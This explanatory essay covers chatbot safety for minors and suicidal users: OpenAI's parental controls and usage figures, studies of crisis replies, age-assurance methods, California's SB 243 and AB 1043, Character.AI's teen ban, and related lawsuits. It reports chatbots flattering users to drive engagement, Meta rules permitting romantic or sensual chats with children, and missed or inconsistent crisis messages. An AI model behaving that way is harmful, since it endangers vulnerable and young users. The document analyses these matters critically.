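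Many adult users were also angry to learn that OpenAI reviewed chats and could report threats against other people to the police (Al-Sibai, *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*). Reporting a suicidal user raises a further difficulty, because that person has not threatened anyone else and sending an armed officer may make the crisis worse.

OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise false alarms, but thought it "better to act and alert a parent" than to stay silent, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. That seems right for a child in immediate danger, since an unnecessary conversation with a parent usually does much less harm than a missed warning.

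The bigger limitation is that parents have to set up the controls. Newton thought the feature could save lives and noted that no other chatbot maker had introduced it. But he complained that it gave parents yet another app to manage. Neither Garcia nor the Raines knew what their sons were telling a chatbot, and parents who see no danger have little reason to link accounts. The controls also do nothing for adults, and several of the suits grouped with the Raine case are about adults who died.

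### Altman's plan to relax the limits

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would loosen some of ChatGPT's restrictions. In a post quoted in the Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution over mental health. He said this had made it less enjoyable for many users, and OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems. He also said a new version would have more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o, and verified adults would be able to get erotica from December.

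Only about a month earlier, OpenAI had promised to put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, as recounted in *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. On the 17 October episode of Hard Fork, Roose and Newton spent about four minutes on the later announcement. They contrasted it with the new parental controls, questioned whether OpenAI could have dealt with the mental health risks so quickly, and suspected that the company was bringing back the more flattering personality to increase engagement.

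OpenAI can relax the rules for adults without weakening protection for children only if it can tell them apart. The hosts' worry about flattery was better founded, because flattery was one of the alleged defects in the Raine case and adults can be suicidal too. Altman's announcement contained no data showing that the risk had fallen.

### What OpenAI's usage figures measure

Two weeks later, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15 per cent of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, which would make this about 1.2 million people a week.

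That is an estimate of how many people write such messages in a week, not of suicide attempts or deaths. It leaves out anyone who hides their intentions and may include some people whose words the software misread. OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers substantially. The same person can be counted in more than one week, so multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total.

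The figure shows that a very large number of people depend on how ChatGPT replies, but it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In a US government survey for 2023, about 5 per cent of adults reported serious thoughts of suicide during the previous year, and 1.4 per cent had made a plan. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will therefore have many who are suicidal for reasons unrelated to it. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the risk, researchers would have to compare similar people who do and do not use it, or follow users over time.

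The post also included a test of those replies. In OpenAI's automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met the company's own standard 91 per cent of the time, up from 77 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI also reported more than 95 per cent reliability in longer conversations, which it had admitted in August were a weakness. The remaining 9 per cent should not be applied to the 1.2 million users, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty.

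### Independent tests of chatbot replies

On the day the Raines sued, Ryan McBain of the research organisation RAND and his colleagues published a test of ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They wrote 30 questions related to suicide, and 13 clinical experts rated how risky it would be to answer each one directly. The researchers asked each chatbot every question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the highest-risk questions, and ChatGPT and Claude always directly answered the lowest-risk ones. But the chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish between the risk levels in the middle. Because each question was asked separately, the test could not measure how the chatbots respond after months of conversation.

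Ryan Brewster and colleagues compared companion chatbots with general-purpose assistants in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in October 2025. Posing as teenagers, they presented 25 chatbots with three emergencies: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug use. The assistants responded appropriately in 83 per cent of conversations and referred the supposed teenager to a source of help in 73 per cent. For the companions, the figures were 22 and 11 per cent. The study covered only 75 conversations, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a gap this wide supports the hosts' objection to leaving the response to the character.

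General-purpose assistants are not reliable either. In a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions. They varied the details of 60 cases written by clinicians to produce 960 replies. When the imagined patient had suicidal thoughts, the crisis message appeared unpredictably and was sometimes missing from the more alarming cases. More than a year after Roose failed to trigger Character.AI's crisis message, OpenAI, a much larger company, still could not show its own consistently, though it has released newer models since the study.

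## Keeping minors away from companion chatbots: company bans and new laws

On 22 August 2025, Roose and Newton interviewed Jeff Horwitz, a Reuters reporter who had obtained Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. On 14 August, Horwitz had reported that the rules let the chatbots engage children "in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The same day, he published the story of a cognitively impaired man who died while travelling to meet a Meta chatbot he believed was real (Hendrix, 2025, *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*).

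Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, replied that the examples were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them, according to Zeteo. This is hard to accept in full, because Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document, which made the permission company policy. The rules don't show how often the chatbots had such conversations with children. But outsiders could not see the rules, and Meta changed them only after a reporter asked, which is a good reason not to leave the matter entirely to companies.

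There are three broad remedies. A company can give minors a safer version of its chatbot, such as one without romantic role-play, or ban them from companion chatbots. Lawmakers can also require companies to protect every user, for example by showing a crisis message to anyone who mentions suicide.

A company must know which users are minors to give them a safer version or ban them. Duties owed to every user mostly avoid this requirement and also protect adults like the man in Horwitz's story. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford said anyone experiencing loneliness might be vulnerable, and worried that policymakers would focus on age gates at the expense of adults.

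### How a company can establish a user's age

Every method of age assurance lets in some minors, shuts out some adults, or does both. The more reliable methods tend to require more personal data.

| Method | Data needed | Minors it may let in | Adults it may shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A date of birth | Anyone willing to lie | Almost nobody |
| Identity document | A picture of the document, often with a selfie | Those who use someone else's document | Those who have no document or won't upload one |
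| Facial age estimation | A photo or video of the face | Those who look older | Those who look younger |
| Age prediction | Records of how the person uses the service | Those whose habits resemble an adult's | Those whose habits resemble a teenager's |
| Device setting | An age entered when someone sets up the device | Those who set up their own device, or whose parents enter the wrong age | Those using a device set up for a child |

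Facial age estimates are least useful close to the age limit. When the US standards institute NIST tested six programs on a set of visa photographs in 2024, the most accurate was off by an average of about three years. An error of that size often matters for a 17-year-old but rarely for a 40-year-old. Identity documents are more exact, but a company that collects them, or its contractor, can expose them in a breach. In 2025, a breach at the chat service Discord exposed identity images from about 70,000 users. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites it as an example of the risk of having each site run its own checks.

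OpenAI chose age prediction, which it began introducing on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. The software estimates a user's age from how old the account is, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. If the estimate is that someone is probably under 18, ChatGPT switches to a version that restricts sexual and violent role-play and depictions of self-harm, among other things. Adults moved to this version by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona, for example with a selfie.

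OpenAI did not publish error rates at launch. In March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. That rate may have improved since.

The number of adults wrongly flagged matters too. Suppose a service has a million users, a tenth of them minors, and its software misses 12 per cent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults (a figure chosen only for illustration). It would treat 12,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, and about a third of the people it flagged would be adults. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by flagging anyone even slightly likely to be one, but more adults would then have to prove their age. Age prediction therefore means fewer people have to hand over a document or a selfie, but it doesn't remove the need for such checks.

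### The device setting that the hosts preferred

On the 17 October episode, Roose and Newton preferred the approach in AB 1043, a California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Hard Fork described it, a parent enters the child's age while setting up a device, and nobody has to upload a driving licence to an unfamiliar company. The device then tells apps only the user's age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. *Age verification signals* (2026), from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the signal as non-identifying.

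The hosts were right about privacy. But the California Legislature's *Digital Age Assurance Act* relies on a parent to report the child's age and does not require anyone to check it against a document, although people often call the scheme age verification. A parent's report should be more honest than that of a child who wants to use an app. The scheme works best for a young child whose parent sets up the phone, and less well for a 16-year-old who buys a phone second-hand or borrows an adult's laptop.

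Large technology companies supported the law. App makers had an obvious reason to, since it shifts much of the work of establishing age to parents and operating system makers, chiefly Apple and Google. But the law also treats a developer that receives the age signal as knowing the user's age range, which will make it harder for a chatbot company to claim it didn't know a user was 14.

### What SB 243 requires

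That knowledge matters under SB 243, California's companion chatbot law, because some of its duties apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. The state Senate approved the final version 33 to 3 and the Assembly 59 to 1, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The California Legislature's statute *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts customer-service bots, limited video-game characters and some voice assistants. There is a good argument that the law also covers ChatGPT, because it has memory and people use it as a confidant, but a court could disagree.

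For every user, a company has to:

- say clearly that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell the user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal costs and damages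 of at least $1,000 per violation.

The law does not ban minors from using companion chatbots or require companies to determine users' ages. It also does not require a character to drop its role, so a company could show a crisis message beside the chat while the character continued, provided that the character's replies contained no prohibited material. Nomi's chief executive had conceded a similar compromise to Newton.

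A count of referrals is weak evidence that the rest of a conversation was safe, as the dispute over ChatGPT's many referrals of Adam Raine shows. The duty to prevent harmful content is more demanding, but the statute sets no standard for how often a protocol must succeed. The right to sue may therefore matter more than the annual report, because a court can examine what the chatbot wrote.

Roose and Newton thought California was filling a gap left by Congress and noted that its laws often influence the rest of the country. They were not enthusiastic about the whole package, and considered SB 53, a transparency law for developers of the most advanced models, toothless.

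Some child-safety groups had a similar complaint about SB 243. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch withdrew their support in September 2025, after late amendments weakened the bill. They preferred AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed SB 243, saying its restrictions might amount to a total ban on minors using such products. The industry group TechNet had objected that SB 243's definition was too broad and could reach general-purpose models.

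TechNet was right that the definition was broad, but a narrower one would have missed much of the problem. A law limited to products sold as friends or fictional characters would have covered the chatbot Setzer used but probably not the one Raine used. LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2025) lists a bill, amended in January 2026, that would change the section of SB 243 containing the safeguards.

### Character.AI's ban

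On 29 October 2025, sixteen days after Newsom signed SB 243, Character.AI went much further than the law required by announcing that it would remove open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. It would first limit their chats to two hours a day. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, according to the announcement quoted by Fortune (2025).

The company said it was acting on news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). If the worry is that a teenager may become too attached to a character, or neglect other people for it, removing sexual or violent replies won't be enough, which is an argument for a ban over a safer version. The company gave no evidence on how common such harm was. Its announcement also left out the lawsuits by families,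 as Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out.

To enforce the ban, Character.AI built software that estimated a user's age partly from the characters they chose to talk to and partly from other data from the site and outside companies. Choosing characters set in a high school may suggest that a user is a teenager, though many adults also enjoy school stories. The Verge's *Character ai under 18 chat ban* reported that adults the software mistook for minors could prove their age through Persona. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the age checks and about harm to people the ban did not cover. The campaign group ParentsTogether, in *Better World*, welcomed the ban but said it was unclear how the company would enforce it.

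On the 31 October episode, the hosts called the ban a dramatic step by a major AI company. They did not expect it to make the rest of the industry change at once, though they thought Congress might now ask Meta and OpenAI why they hadn't done the same. Character.AI had less to lose than it seemed, because it was already in decline after its founders left, and it reported that under 10 per cent of its users were minors. Hard Fork noted that this figure relied on the ages users gave, so it missed minors who had claimed to be adults. The hosts thought the underlying conflict was that companies want people to be deeply engaged with their chatbots but don't want responsibility for the resulting relationships.

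### Whether other companies followed

The hosts' prediction was largely right. OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and gave them a restricted version. Meta at first did something similar. In October 2025 it announced controls that would let parents turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until a new version was ready. This resembled Character.AI's ban, but it was temporary, and teenagers could still use Meta's general-purpose assistant.

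Meta announced the suspension shortly before a trial in New Mexico, where the state accused it of failing to protect children on its platforms, so Character.AI's example was probably not the main reason. The state's court filings included internal messages in which employees said that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026) notes that the messages don't prove that he did, but Meta had released the chatbots to teenagers without those controls.

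The difference between the companies' approaches matters because Character.AI was never where most teenagers talked to AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of American 13- to 17-year-olds in autumn 2025, 59 per cent said they used ChatGPT and 9 per cent said they used Character.AI. Most of the ChatGPT users probably did not use it as a companion. But a teenager who loses access to a character on one app can ask a general-purpose assistant to play it, unless the assistant's restrictions prevent that.

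### What happens to teenagers who lose a companion

Taking away a companion chatbot may be dangerous for a teenager who depends on it. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids in Wake of Chatbot Ban*, an expert told parents that some suicidal behaviour had followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot and that the weeks around the ban could be "a vulnerable time". KQED also reported that Setzer became despondent after his mother took his phone away, and that she later understood this as a mix of withdrawal and grief.

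There is better evidence from adults. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions in 2023, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard analysed users' posts and found many mourning the companion they had known, with signs of worse mental health. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down later that year, Jaime Banks of Syracuse University surveyed its users and found reactions ranging from indifference to grief like that after a death. These users were adults who chose to post or answer a survey, so the studies can't show how many teenagers would react badly.

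The risk is more a reason to end access gradually and with support than to keep teenagers on the app. If losing a companion can cause such distress, it is safer for a child never to form the attachment. Character.AI allowed just under four weeks between the announcement and the deadline, and its daily limit gave teenagers some time to adjust. That was better than cutting them off overnight, though perhaps not long enough for someone who had talked to the same character for a year.

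The ban took effect as planned, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. To measure whether it helped, researchers would have to follow teenagers who lost access, including those who moved to other chatbots, and compare them with similar teenagers who had not lost a companion. Counting blocked accounts would not be enough. A company can also reverse its own ban, and Character.AI's platform is now being sold out of bankruptcy.

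### The federal government and the states

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested and monitored companion chatbots for harm to children. The companies included Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet. The agency issued the orders under its power to study industries, so they did not accuse the companies of breaking the law. Five days later Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on chatbots.

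Republican Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, and Democrat Richard Blumenthal announced the GUARD Act the day before Character.AI's ban. The bill would prohibit AI companions for minors nationwide and require companies to verify every user's age. A self-reported birth date would not be enough, so adults would have to give up some privacy to keep children out. Another bill, the AI LEAD Act, would establish duties to all users by allowing product liability claims over AI systems in federal court. Congress had passed neither bill by the spring of 2026.

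States could act sooner because they already had consumer protection laws. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general cited Meta's rules in a letter warning AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI later that year, followed by eight other states. States can bring such suits against companies that no new chatbot law covers, but they usually do so after the harm has occurred.

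### What the social media verdicts mean for chatbots

In March 2026, two juries found social media companies liable for harming young users. A Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million against Meta and YouTube's owner, Google, and a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million on Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Jury Verdicts Ignite Internet Free Speech Debates* (2026). A later headline in Hard Fork's reading list gave the amount Meta had to pay in New Mexico as $567 million. Roose and Newton discussed what the verdicts might mean for AI chatbots in the 3 April episode of Hard Fork, *The Future of Addictive Design + Going Deep at DeepMind + HatGPT* (2026).

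The Los Angeles case concerned features that kept young people on the apps, such as endless feeds and notifications. By suing over design, the plaintiff could avoid much of Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Some free-speech advocates objected that juries would in effect punish companies for speech. Newton disagreed in Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*, published two days before the episode, arguing that it is possible to regulate design while protecting speech.

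Chatbot companies may have weaker protection under Section 230 than social media companies, because their own software writes the replies. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover generative AI. Companion chatbots also have features comparable to those in the Los Angeles case, such as messages that invite a user back. A jury willing to find a company negligent for an endless feed might well find the same of a company whose chatbot messages a lonely child first.

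The comparison is weaker when a family's main complaint is about what a chatbot wrote. Judge Conway allowed Garcia's claims over design but not over the ideas expressed in the chats, and the social media juries did not have to decide whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. The juries also did not decide whether a product had caused a suicide, so their verdicts give bereaved families little help in proving causation. The verdicts may still make chatbot companies more willing to settle and to remove features that hold children's attention.
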